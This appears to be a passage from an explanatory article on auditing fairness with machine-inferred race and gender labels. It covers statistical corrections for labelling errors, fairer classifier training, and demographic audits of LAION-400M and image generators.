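Z is the information the labeller used, here the neighbourhood, and Y is the outcome. The indicator 1(A=u) is 1 for members of group u and 0 for everyone else, and P(A=u) is the group's share of applicants. The covariance is positive when members of u do better than other people with the same Z, and E averages it over all values of Z. This lender treated both groups alike within each neighbourhood, so the covariance is zero and the estimate is exact.

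In the second version of the example, the lender favoured group B within each neighbourhood. The covariance for group A is then −0.021. Dividing by A's share of 0.5 gives an error of 4.2 points, so the estimate for A is 59.2% instead of 55%. The estimate for B is too low by the same amount. The weighted gap is therefore 18.4 points, compared with a true gap of 10 and the 46 points found by labelling by neighbourhood.

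On real mortgage applications, Chen and colleagues found that weighting understated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while ordinary labels overstated them. The formula explains this result, because white applicants were more likely to be approved than Black or Hispanic applicants from the same area.

The covariance also disappears if the audited model bases its decision only on information that the labeller also uses. Giving both models the same photograph doesn't guarantee this, because even a calibrated labeller may not use all the details that affect the audited model's decision.

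The office door example from the previous section shows the problem. Suppose the labeller uses only hair length and all 1,000 men have short hair. It gives the 800 long-haired women a 100% probability of being women. It gives everyone with short hair a 17% probability, because 200 of those 1,200 people are women. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet the weighted failure rates are 2.8% for women and 5.8% for men, while the true rates are 5.6% and 3.0%.

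Weighting also fails for the lender with the 20-point gap. Two in three people with the minority label belong to the minority, as do 1.2% of everyone else. Weighting by these correct probabilities gives a gap of 11.1 points, further from the true 20 than the uncorrected 13.1. This lender treats people according to their true group, so applicants with the same label but different true groups have different chances, and the covariance isn't zero.

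Wrong probabilities increase the error. If the auditor calibrated the labeller on a dataset with equal groups, the minority label would carry a probability of 95% instead of 67%, and the weighted gap would be 7.9 points. A softmax score may be wrong even on the dataset where the auditor first tried it. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) similarly warns that ready-made race classifiers may not be calibrated for the people in a particular audit.

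Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, still recommend measuring gender gaps with probabilities rather than fixed labels. They argue that a guess about any one person has less authority when it is part of a group total, and that an auditor can check whether the probabilities are calibrated by gathering real data.

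If an audit compares error rates, such as how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid, the group probabilities must take account of who actually repaid as well as applicants' features. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) shows that probabilities based on features alone generally give the wrong answer, however many applicants there are.

### Inverting known error rates

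If labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − e1 − e2, and an auditor who knows both error shares can divide by that number. For the lender, 10 of the 865 people with the majority label belong to the minority, and 45 of the 135 with the minority label belong to the majority:

13.1 ÷ (1 − 0.012 − 0.333) = 20 points

The obvious source for the error shares is a public test collection. Suppose the collection has 500 people from each group. The same labeller gives 525 of them the majority label, 50 wrongly, and 475 the minority label, 25 wrongly. The error shares are now 9.5% and 5.3%, and the corrected gap is 13.1 ÷ 0.852, or 15.4 points. This correction recovers only a third of what the labelling errors removed from the gap.

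These shares depend on the size of each group, so they don't carry over to a different population. The rates within each true group may. The labeller recognises 90% of the minority and mislabels 5% of the majority in both datasets, and the auditor can use those rates to work out how many of the 780 approved applicants belong to the minority. Of these applicants, 90 have the minority label. If m is the true number:

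90 = 0.90 × m + 0.05 × (780 − m)

This gives m = 60. The same calculation for all 1,000 applicants gives 100 minority members, so their approval rate is 60%. That leaves 900 majority applicants, of whom 720 were approved, or 80%, so the gap is again 20 points.

Quantification estimates the size of groups without deciding who belongs to them. Fabris and colleagues apply it separately to the people a model accepts and those it rejects. They show that the weighted estimator and the ordinary count of labels are both quantification methods, and that other quantification methods measured approval gaps more accurately in five sets of experiments. In some of these experiments, they deliberately made the audited population differ from the one used to build the estimator.

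Inversion is unreliable when the minority is small. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 applicants belong to the minority, and the labeller mislabels 4% of the majority in the lender's photographs, rather than the 5% it mislabelled in the test collection. It gives the minority label to 486 people. An auditor using the 5% rate would expect 500 such labels even if there were no minority applicants, and so would calculate that the minority has −16 members. Even with the correct rates, inversion multiplies random variation in the measured gap by about 5.4 for a minority this small.

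The choice of labeller can reduce the correction needed. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) finds that, for a fixed overall error rate and errors unrelated to the outcome, the best labeller for measuring a gap is the one whose error rate differs most between groups. For example, with two equal groups and 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 20 points appears as 16 points if the errors are spread evenly and 16.7 points if they all fall on one group.

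These corrections don't work when labelling errors are correlated with the outcome. At the office door, a labeller that labelled half of the short-haired women as men gave a gap of −0.5 points, although the door failed 2.6 points more often for women. Dividing by the correct 1 − e1 − e2 only changes the −0.5 to −0.6. The auditor would need separate error rates for people the door locked out and people it let in, because the labeller mislabelled 36% of the women who were locked out but only 8% of the other women. A public face dataset can't be used to estimate those rates, because it doesn't record whether this door opened for each person.

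### Estimating the error rates from three labellers

Zhu and colleagues estimate error rates without true labels by having three labellers label everyone and counting how often each combination of labels occurs. With two groups, there are seven unknowns: the minority's share of the population and two error rates for each labeller. Three labellers can produce eight combinations, whose shares add up to 100%, so the counts provide seven equations, whereas two labellers would provide only three equations for five unknowns. The auditor can then invert the estimated error rates as before, using either one set of rates for everybody or a separate set for each outcome.

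The method requires every labeller to do better than random guessing. It also requires their mistakes to be independent within each true group, so that knowing one labeller mislabelled a woman does not help predict whether another did too. Zhu and colleagues' proof also assumes that all three labellers have the same error rates.

They first tested the method on models that predict reoffending, using COMPAS, the US defendant records for which surname-based labels had given a disparity of 0.02 instead of more than 0.10. They used three classifiers that predict from a name whether someone is Black, with an average accuracy of 69%.

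The second test used the smile detector and celebrity photographs from the previous section. The table shows the error in the measured gap as a percentage of the true gap. The ranges cover seven models that predict reoffending, and the percentages in the headings are label accuracies.

| Method | Defendants (69%) | Celebrities (82%) | Celebrities (58%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected labels | 41–51% | 7% | 78% |
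| Weighting by probability | 58–67% | 12% | 78% |
| Three labellers, one set of error rates | 11–31% | 21% | 9% |
| Three labellers, separate rates for each outcome | 15–45% | 5% | 20% |

The method helped most when the labels were poor. With the best labels in the table, using one set of error rates tripled the error. As with the lender above, weighting was never more accurate than using the uncorrected labels.

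The photograph results are weaker evidence than they look, because the experiment had only one real gender classifier. Zhu and colleagues added random mistakes to its labels and generated the other two labellers from the altered labels. They chose the mistakes to satisfy the independence requirement, so the test doesn't show how the correction performs with three real image models.

Three vision-language models probably don't meet the requirement. They learn from overlapping collections of web images, and some share components. LLaVA, for example, uses a version of CLIP to process images. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained models confidently chose the same wrong answer without using the picture. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues hid workers' faces, four models labelled nearly all the hairdressers male. If such pictures showed real women,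 the models would make the same mistake about the same people.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used text questions rather than images, and when there are only two groups, any two wrong labels for the same person match. An auditor would therefore need to measure how often models are wrong about the same people.

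Shared mistakes make the labellers look more accurate than they are. In the extreme case, three identical labellers would never disagree, so the method would estimate their error rate as zero and the lender's gap would stay at 13.1 points.

Zhu and colleagues advise choosing labellers trained on different data and testing them for statistical independence. Without true labels, such a test can't show whether the labellers' mistakes are independent. Any two useful labellers will agree more often than chance because both can partly tell the groups apart, and the test can't separate that agreement from shared mistakes. A fourth labeller would help because there would then be 15 equations for nine unknowns, and a poor fit would show that something is wrong.

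Zhu and colleagues also claim that weak labellers protect privacy. If a labeller's answer is wrong 40% of the time for everyone, a given label is at most 1.5 times as likely for a member of one group as for a member of the other. Someone who started with no idea of a person's group could become at most 60% sure from that label. But the method needs three independent labels for each person, and if all three agree, the figure rises to 77%. In the celebrity experiment, the weak labels came from a classifier that was about 93% accurate, and a company that did the same would still have that classifier.

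### Bounding the worst case

An auditor who makes no assumption about which people the labeller gets wrong can still calculate the largest true gap that fits the data. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, do this for the gaps in how often a model accepts people it should accept and how often it accepts people it should reject. The calculation requires the outcomes by machine label and the share of all people whom the labeller wrongly puts in each group.

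Suppose all 1,000 loan applicants would repay, so the lender should accept everyone. The auditor knows that 45 people labelled as minority belong to the majority and 10 people labelled as majority belong to the minority, but not who they are. In the worst case for the minority, the lender approved all 45 and refused all 10. Only 45 of the 100 minority applicants got loans, compared with 735 of the 900 majority applicants, a gap of 36.7 percentage points. In the opposite case, the lender refused all 45 and approved all 10. Every minority applicant got a loan, and the minority's approval rate was 24.4 percentage points higher than the majority's.

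This range includes the true gap of 20 points, but it also includes zero. The method is more useful with accurate labels and groups of equal size. If a gender labeller is right 97% of the time and errs equally in both directions, the true gap is within 6 points of the measured one. If the audit covers only qualified people, and they make up half of the total, the margin doubles to 12 points, because all the mistakes might be in that half.

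The bounds hold only if the labeller is accurate enough compared with the audited model. The auditor can check this without true labels for the people in the audit. The labeller's error shares must also come from the same population as the audit. Shares taken from a dataset with equally sized groups would cause the same problem here as they did for inversion.

*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) uses separate datasets that each lack some of the information, such as one with group labels and another with outcomes. It considers every combination of group and outcome consistent with all of them. In its tests, the average over these possibilities came close to the true fairness figure, but the tests involved few variables and one type of measure.

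### Adding a sample of true labels

An auditor can learn about the labeller's mistakes most directly by asking a sample of the people in the audit which group they belong to. The auditor measures the gap in this sample with both the true labels and the machine labels, subtracts the machine-label gap from the true-label gap, and adds the result to the machine-label gap for everyone in the audit. If the sample is random, this works even when the labelling errors are correlated with the outcome.

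Measuring the gap precisely from true labels alone takes many answers, because a random sample contains few minority members. If the lender had many more applicants in the same proportions and asked 1,000 of them, only about 100 would belong to the minority, and the margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about 10 points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many answers. The machine labels add information about the applicants who were not asked, so they can narrow the margin without more questions.

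Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, use a small sample to find out which way two simple estimates err. One is the weighted estimator. The other is the slope of a straight line fitted to outcomes against group probabilities, which for the lender gives the same answer as inverting the error rates. The true gap lies between the two estimates if the covariance of outcome and true group among people with the same probability has the same sign as the covariance of outcome and probability among people in the same group. The researchers use the sample to check whether the signs match.

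The lender's two estimates are 11.1 and 20 points, and the true gap is at the upper end. For the lender that favoured group B within neighbourhoods, the estimates are 18.4 and 115 points, but the true gap is 10. The signs differ in this case, so the auditor would know from the sample not to rely on the range.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on models predicting voter turnout in six southern US states, using race probabilities based on names and addresses. They used the true race of 1,500 out of 150,000 voters in each state. Allowing for sampling error, the range always included the true gap. On average, it was 3.8 times narrower than the range from an earlier method that used no such sample, and it almost always showed which group had the higher rate. The earlier method's ranges ran from −50 to +50 points.

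The more recent *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) deals with audits in which everyone's group is known but the true medical outcome is known for only a few patients. It uses those patients to learn how the outcome relates to the audited model's score and other recorded facts, then fills in the outcome for everyone else. In audits based on health records and medical images, adding the unlabelled patients in this way cut the variance of the estimates by about half, as much as doubling the number of labelled patients would. A similar reduction in variance would shrink the lender's 10-point margin to about 7.

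Their regression includes the audited model's score and final decision. This keeps the filled-in outcomes right on average for the comparisons in the audit, even if the regression is wrong in other ways. An auditor who fills in missing groups could likewise include the outcome, so that the estimated number of minority members is right among both approved and refused applicants.

*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) builds a labeller on a related principle. A multiaccurate proxy has the right average over many chosen sets of people, such as everyone a model accepts, but can be poor at classifying individuals. The office door locks out 86 people, 56 of them women. A multiaccurate proxy would give those 86 people probabilities of being a woman that add up to about 56, while the hair-length labeller's add up to 28. Training such a proxy requires a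 dataset with people's true groups, and the developer has to know in advance what kinds of models people will audit with it.

An auditor with a limited budget also has to decide whom to ask. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) studied this with breast cancer images from Black and white patients, where the missing labels were the diagnoses. Choosing the cases the classifier was least certain about was barely better than using the human labels alone. A selection rule optimised for the purpose did considerably better, even though the classifier was poor. For group labels, the auditor could ask more people with the minority label, then give their answers less weight to restore the right proportions.

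These corrections depend on who is willing to state their race. If people who were refused a loan are less willing, the sample has the same kind of bias as the machine labels. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) therefore examines both randomly and non-randomly missing race and sex labels. It also measures how much results vary across random seeds when no labels are missing. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could carry out the audit, or that companies could link their records to existing race data in a way that protects privacy. The labels must also describe the attribute being measured, so a sample labelled by annotators can correct a measurement of perceived race but not one of self-identified race.

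### Choosing a correction

Even a small random sample of true labels is more useful than another labeller, because it can reveal a false assumption behind the other corrections. The last column shows each method's estimate of the lender's gap, which is actually 20 points.

| Correction | Data needed | Assumption | How it fails | Lender's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Correct group probabilities | Outcome unrelated to group among people the labeller can't tell apart | Gap too small, too large or reversed | 11.1 |
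| Inverting error rates | Error rates for each true group | Rates carry over, and errors are unrelated to the outcome unless the rates are known for each outcome | Small mistakes in the rates can ruin the result for small groups | 20, or 15.4 with error shares from equal groups |
| Three labellers | Three labels per person | Independent mistakes within each group | Shared mistakes go uncorrected | 20 if independent, 13.1 if identical |
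| Worst-case bounds | Shares of people wrongly put in each group | Labeller accurate enough, and shares from the same population | Range too wide to be useful | −24.4 to 36.7 |
| Sample of true labels | True group for some people in the audit | Random sample and honest answers | Too few minority members, or selective non-response | About 20, within 10 points using 1,000 true labels alone |

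## Training fairer classifiers and auditing image collections with machine labels

The corrections above fix a measurement but don't change the audited model. To improve the model, a developer needs a group label for every training photograph, not only accurate group totals. Zhang and Chunara (2024), in *Leveraging CLIP for Inferring Sensitive Information and Improving Model Fairness*, used CLIP to infer these labels. A longer version of the study added LLaVA-NeXT and GPT-4o and tested all three models on UTKFace and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

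### Showing a classifier more of what it gets wrong

One of their classifiers learns to recognise blond hair. The training photographs already record hair colour, and the vision-language model adds a gender label. This gives four groups: blond women, blond men, and women and men with other hair. During each pass through the training data, the program calculates every group's average loss, a number that is high when the classifier's answers are badly wrong. It then draws photographs from the groups in proportion to their loss:

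w = the group's average loss ÷ the sum of all the groups' average losses

After the first pass, the program smooths the change:

new probability = 0.3 × w + 0.7 × previous probability

If the four average losses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the last group supplies 60% of the photographs, however small the group is. If all four losses then become equal, its w drops to 25% and its probability falls to 49.5%.

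Blond men are rare in CelebA, so a classifier can do well overall by associating blond hair with women. Without correction, accuracy averaged 84.5% across the four groups, but worst-group accuracy was 55.2%. The table shows worst-group accuracy in all four experiments. The fourth column gives the best result from four competing methods, none of which used group labels.

| Classifier learns | Groups compared | No correction | Best rival | CLIP labels | LLaVA-NeXT labels | GPT-4o labels |
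|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 55.2% | 82.3% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Gender (UTKFace) | Age | 86.4% | 87.9% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Age (UTKFace) | Race | 76.9% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Race (UTKFace) | Gender | 87.8% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 88.2% |

The gain on blond hair is very large, but most of it didn't require gender labels. The best competing method, which groups similar-looking images into clusters and balances the clusters, raised worst-group accuracy by 27 points. Machine labels added another 4 to 6 points. In the bottom two rows of the table, they barely improved on the best competing method, and the improvement on race is smaller than the variation between training runs. Accuracy did not fall elsewhere, and on CelebA the average across groups rose to about 92%.

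Zhang and Chunara could verify these gains because both collections come with group labels. A company without such labels would have to evaluate its new classifier with the same machine labels it trained with, so the distortions described earlier would affect the results. It would also lack a way to decide when to stop training. The researchers kept the version of the classifier with the best group-averaged accuracy on a separate set of photographs, and calculating that average also requires group labels.

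They have since changed the method. The abstract of the latest version criticises approaches that simply emphasise high-loss examples, because these are not directly tied to a particular definition of fairness. The new method derives its training objectives from whichever fairness measure the developer chooses, such as equal opportunity, which means that people who should get a positive result are equally likely to get one whatever their group. The figures in the table are for the older sampling rule.

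### Which mislabelled photographs matter

The labels in these experiments were far from perfect. CLIP's adjusted Rand index for age on UTKFace was 0.45, far below its score for gender and equivalent to about 84% accuracy if the two age groups were equally large. LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.51 on race, the lowest of the three models.

To test how much the label errors hurt performance, Zhang and Chunara corrected a random share of the mistakes in the worst age labels and the worst race labels, then trained again. They repeated this with more corrections each time until every label was right. Worst-group accuracy was higher than the uncorrected classifier's at every step, and training with perfect labels worked about as well as training with the original ones.

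Their explanation is that the labeller mostly mislabels photographs that hardly affect training. A vision-language model usually labels a person correctly when the sensitive attribute is obvious in the picture. These are also the pictures where the attribute misleads the classifier and causes most of its errors. When the attribute is hard to see, it misleads the classifier less.

Suppose a data set includes 100 blond men. The classifier easily recognises the hair colour of 60 of them, with a loss of 0.2, but has a loss of 2.0 on the other 40. The average loss is 0.1 for the 1,000 blond women and for each of the two groups with other hair colours.

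| Gender labels | Share of training draws that show one of the 40 difficult men |
|---|---|
| All correct | 30% |
| 20 easy men labelled as women | 39% |
| 20 difficult men labelled as women | 17% |

The last two rows have the same number of mistakes. In the middle row the mistakes help, because the men who remain in the group are harder to classify on average. In the bottom row, the 20 mislabelled men are placed in a large group that the classifier handles well, and together these men make up less than 0.3% of the draws.

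The favourable case, in which the labeller and the classifier err on different images, is plausible for the tasks in the study. A labeller is most likely to mistake a long-haired blond man for a woman, but a classifier that links blond hair with women will probably still get his hair colour right. A labeller that sorts people into "young" and "old" will mostly err near the boundary, while gender classifiers are least accurate on small children, whose age group is obvious.

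The office door from the earlier sections is the unfavourable case for this sampling rule. Its face-recognition system fails most often for short-haired women, the same women the labeller mistakes for men. If the company retrained the system with this rule, the labeller would put many of the women who most needed extra attention in the men's group.

The correction experiment can't rule this out. It used only UTKFace, where the sampling rule had gained 4.4 points with CLIP's age labels and 2.6 with LLaVA-NeXT's race labels, so better labels had little room to show an effect. It also removed some of the labellers' own mistakes at random, but never moved mistakes onto the high-loss photographs.

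### Training as the labels get worse

Other experiments found much less tolerance for bad labels. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) compared two common ways of balancing groups: discarding examples from the large groups and giving the small ones more weight. Worst-group accuracy fell by similar amounts under both as the group labels got noisier. With only 5% of the labels wrong, a method that used no group labels could beat methods that relied on them.

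Even a 5% error rate can distort small groups in training, for the same reason as in an audit. If 5% of the gender labels are switched at random in a set of 20,000 blond women and 1,000 blond men, the group labelled male loses 50 men and gains 1,000 women, so just over half of it is female. A developer who gives that group extra weight is mostly giving extra weight to women. Random switching also affects difficult and easy photographs equally often, which may partly explain why these results look worse than Zhang and Chunara's.

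A developer who can afford some real labels can avoid part of the problem. In the main experiments of *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), about 10% of the training examples had a known group. Accuracy for the minority group rose as that share increased. One method, which trains for the worst-case assignment of unlabelled examples to groups, did better than a simpler method at several of the lower shares but then stopped improving. The simpler method, which focuses on whichever labelled group has the highest loss, kept improving until it matched training with every label known.

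*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also recommends spending a limited budget on the quality of a small group-labelled set. Its experiments kept the group-labelled examples clean but assigned wrong answers for the main task to up to 40% of the remaining training data, such as "blond" for someone with dark hair. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because the method gave almost no weight to minority examples with wrong answers. A rule that samples more from groups with high loss could perform badly on the same data, because photographs with wrong answers have a high loss and would make it sample more from their groups.

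Some bias correction methods are also less sensitive to wrong labels than others. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* compared six methods and found that the disparate impact remover was the least sensitive. It changes the input data before training so that each feature has a similar distribution in every group. This may be partly because a few wrong labels barely alter a whole distribution, while a method that changes decisions person by person acts on each wrong label directly.

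Sometimes the classifier being corrected also labels its own training images. In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) started with a gender classifier that correctly identified nearly all the men in a mostly East Asian test set but fewer than half of the women. They used it to label FairFace photographs, then trained it further on the photographs with high-confidence labels. In a second version, called pseudo-balancing, they used equal numbers of photographs labelled male and female.

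| Further training | Overall accuracy | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 97.9% | 48.6% |
| Its own labels | 75.7% | 97.4% | 54.1% |
| Its own labels, equal numbers of each gender | 79.8% | 82.4% | 77.3% |
| FairFace's labels | 87.5% | 95.4% | 79.7% |

Balancing cut the gap between men and women from 49 points to 5. Women gained 29 points, but men lost almost 16. When training used FairFace's own labels, women gained slightly more and men lost very little. The balanced version would do better on a fairness measure based only on the gap. But Tan and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether a method improves fairness without harm, so the loss for men counts against balancing.

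The method also gave inconsistent results. When Dong and colleagues used only photographs of East Asian women, balancing reduced accuracy for women in the test set from 74.6% to 44.1%. Every "male" label in such a collection is wrong, so requiring equal numbers of male and female labels makes half of the training labels wrong. Yet with a different rule for selecting confident labels, balancing on the same photographs raised women's accuracy from 36.0% to 60.3%. Under that second rule, using a version of FairFace with as many women as men left women's accuracy at 40.1%, below its starting level.

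Training one model to both infer groups and make decisions carries a further risk. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning* that such a model may improve its fairness score by moving people between groups. For example, suppose a model approves 70 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. If it relabels 20 approved men as women and 20 refused women as men, both groups' approval rates become 50% without any decision changing. Their solution is to stop the fairness objective from influencing the part of the model that infers groups. Zhang and Chunara's method avoids this problem because a separate labeller assigns the groups before training starts.

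### Counting people in a web-scale collection

Researchers can also use machine labels to find out who appears in the data that vision-language models learn from, such as LAION-400M, which developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. The captions in LAION-400M rarely describe everyone in the picture, and the dataset contains too many people to label by hand.

Girrbach and colleagues retrieved 375.7 million of the images. Their classifiers labelled 199,931,986 boxes, each drawn around one person, in 107.5 million of those images. Another model, InternVL3-8B, wrote a short description of each person.

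About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Roughly 28% show people labelled white, about four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. The racial labels cover fewer than half of the boxes because the classifier had too little information to label the rest.

The researchers then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "fraud", and compared the people in those images with the people in the whole collection.

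| Group | Change in share among images with crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A change of +206% means the share roughly tripled, for instance from 2% to 6%. The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest rate of negative captions of any racial group, at 40%.

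These figures describe words that appear near pictures, so they don't show how often captions call people criminals. A caption containing "prosecution", "arrest" or "assault" may belong to a photograph of a lawyer, a police officer or a victim. The list also includes "battery", which on the web often refers to an electrical battery. A model that learns from the captions may still pick up the association, whatever the pictured person's role.

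Labelling errors could push the Middle Eastern figure in either direction. Errors unrelated to the captions would make the true difference look smaller. But the classifier learned race from pictures whose captions contained country names and related words. If many of the pictures with Middle Eastern country names came from news about wars, it may have learned to treat soldiers, weapons or ruined streets as signs that someone is Middle Eastern. It would then apply that label too often to pictures with violent captions, which would make the difference look larger. The human check of the labels doesn't show whether this happened, because the researchers didn't select its images by caption. Having people label a few hundred of the images with crime-related captions would show whether it did.

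The researchers looked for topics that appeared unusually often in InternVL3-8B's image descriptions for each combination of gender and race. Middle Eastern men were linked with firearms and the military, white women with beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, and Southeast Asian women with markets and fruit. Some of these links surely exist in the pictures, but others may again come from the model, which itself learned from web images.

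The researchers provide the gender and race labels only on request, to people who accept their terms, and prohibit their use for surveillance, predictive policing and commercial profiling. But the written descriptions are public. One published example describes a woman with long black hair in a blazer, and another describes a person in traditional Middle Eastern dress. Anyone can recover many of the restricted gender labels by searching the descriptions for "woman".

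### From skewed data to skewed models

With labels for the whole collection, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether models copy its imbalances. They used more than 2,600 words for kinds of people, including occupations such as "sailor" and social roles such as "client". For each word, they took the images whose captions contained it, kept those showing only men or only women, and measured the skew in the data as the percentage showing women.

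For CLIP, they measured how much closer each word's embedding was to images of women than to images of men:

skew in CLIP = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities

They then fitted a straight line to predict CLIP's skew from the skew in the data. For the larger of their two word lists, the line accounted for 71% of the variation between words when the test images came from LAION-400M, and for 57% and 64% with two other sets of images. The pattern held across 12 versions of CLIP. More flexible curves explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation.

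The researchers repeated the test with two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which were trained on a related collection. They generated at least 100 pictures for each word and used a vision-language model to label the gender of the people in them. The line accounted for 63% of the variation for one version and 64% for the other.

These percentages measure how well the data predict which words lean male and which lean female. They are not the share of a model's bias that comes from its data, because a model can follow the pattern in its data perfectly and still exaggerate it. If women appear in 50%, 40% and 30% of the training images for three occupations, and in 50%, 30% and 10% of the generated ones, a straight line fits the two sets of figures exactly, although the model has doubled the imbalance. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana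 Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case of such exaggeration, in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women when 25% of the engineers in the training data were women.

The result is also a correlation. To establish the cause, the researchers would have had to change the mix of people in the collection and train a new model on it.

Shared labelling errors could make the match between the training data and the generated pictures look closer than it is. InternVL3-2B, which labelled the Stable Diffusion pictures, was also one of the three models used to label LAION-400M. If it tends to label anyone in a nurse's uniform as female, "nurse" will look more female in both the data and the generated pictures. This is less of a concern for the CLIP results, because the correlation remained strong on the other two image sets, one with human gender labels and one made up of generated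 faces.

The same analysis was inconclusive for race. The collection lacked diversity, so too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't labelled white.

### Labelling pictures of people who don't exist

Auditors of an image generator usually prompt it many times with something like "a nurse" and count how often each perceived attribute appears. The people in the images are imaginary and have no self-identified attributes, so perceived labels are the right ones to use, but they still have to match what viewers would see.

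In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight image generators, all released by 2024, with eight pictures for each of 47,040 prompts. They first compared possible labellers on 1,000 generated pictures that ten people from several backgrounds had labelled.

| Labeller | Sex | Race (4 groups) | Age (3 bands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
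| MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 100% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, trained further on FairFace | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

CLIP scored 87.2% for sex, well below its usual score on photographs of faces, so auditors should check a labeller on the kind of picture they intend to label. It did little better than chance at assigning one of three age bands.

The retrained InternVL, which Luo and colleagues chose for the audit, did much better on race than any model tested on FairFace itself. Part of the reason must be that the audit has only four categories and leaves out the groups that people find hardest to tell apart. Luo and colleagues also say that this labeller surpasses human consensus on ambiguous pictures, but their test can't show this because it treats human labels as the correct answers.

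An audit that has to detect smaller differences needs a more accurate labeller. Smith and colleagues reviewed the research on fairness in image generators and found that most audits set an ideal, such as equal numbers of men and women, but no limit on how far a generator may be from it and still pass. One study that did set a limit found only 8 of 43 occupations within 5 percentage points of the real American workforce. If CLIP had labelled those pictures with 87.2% accuracy and all its mistakes had gone the same way, the mistakes alone could have moved the measured share of women by almost 13 points. Smith and colleagues also criticise comparisons of picture quality between groups for ignoring statistical uncertainty.

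More pictures won't remove errors that a labeller makes consistently. Luo and colleagues report that one picture per prompt gave nearly the same scores as eight, which shows that chance variation between pictures hardly affected the result. But the scores would also be stable if the labeller made the same mistake every time.

Some prompts in *BiasIG* name a group, such as "a female construction worker", and the labeller checks whether the generated image matches, so a labelling error is counted as a generator error. This is a real risk for occupations, because work clothes can affect the labels. The 1,000 test pictures covered every sex, race and age group, but the published figures don't show the labeller's accuracy on women in hard hats.

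The scoring can hide large imbalances even when the labels are right. For prompts that don't name a group, the audit compares the generated shares with the real ones:

score = ½ × (cosine similarity of the two lists of shares + 1)

Shares can't be negative, so their cosine similarity can't be either, and the score can't fall below 50%. A generator that drew only men when half the people should be women would still score 85%. The overall scores of the eight generators, which ranged from 82% to 89%, therefore make the generators look much better than they are. For the prompt "an attractive person", the five generators with published figures drew people labelled white 79% to 100% of the time.

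In pictures of several people, each person should be labelled separately. If a generator drew five groups of nurses with only women and five with only men, the total would be balanced but no picture would be mixed. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found that methods which apply one correction to the whole scene can produce this outcome. Their method locates each person while the picture is forming and steers that person towards a randomly chosen gender and race. They measure diversity within pictures as well as overall balance.

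Labelling errors affect these two measures differently. Random mistakes make a group of similar people look more varied than it is. If a labeller is right about gender 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will label at least one person as a man in about 19% of pictures showing four women. A generator that never shows men and women together could therefore seem to do so that often.

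### Leaving out the difficult categories

*BiasIG* sorts people into White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. Luo and colleagues leave out Hispanic and Latino people because this ethnicity includes people of many appearances, and a labeller could recognise it only by relying on stereotypes. Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people have no category either. If the labeller returns "unknown", the program queries it again and discards the picture if the result is still "unknown".

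The reasoning about stereotypes is sound, but generators still produce images of people who look Latino or Middle Eastern, and the audit has to assign them to a category. The next table compares two hypothetical generators, each with images of 100 people. In the first set, 50 people look white, 30 look Latino or Middle Eastern, and 20 look like members of other groups. In the second, 60 look white, 40 look like members of the other groups, and none look Latino or Middle Eastern.

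| Treatment of people who look Latino or Middle Eastern | White share, first generator | White share, second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Counted separately | 50% | 60% |
| Left out | 71% | 60% |
| Labelled white | 80% | 60% |

The first generator draws fewer white people, but it looks worse if the audit drops the difficult group or counts it as white. A developer who relied on such an audit would choose the second generator, which never draws Latino or Middle Eastern people.

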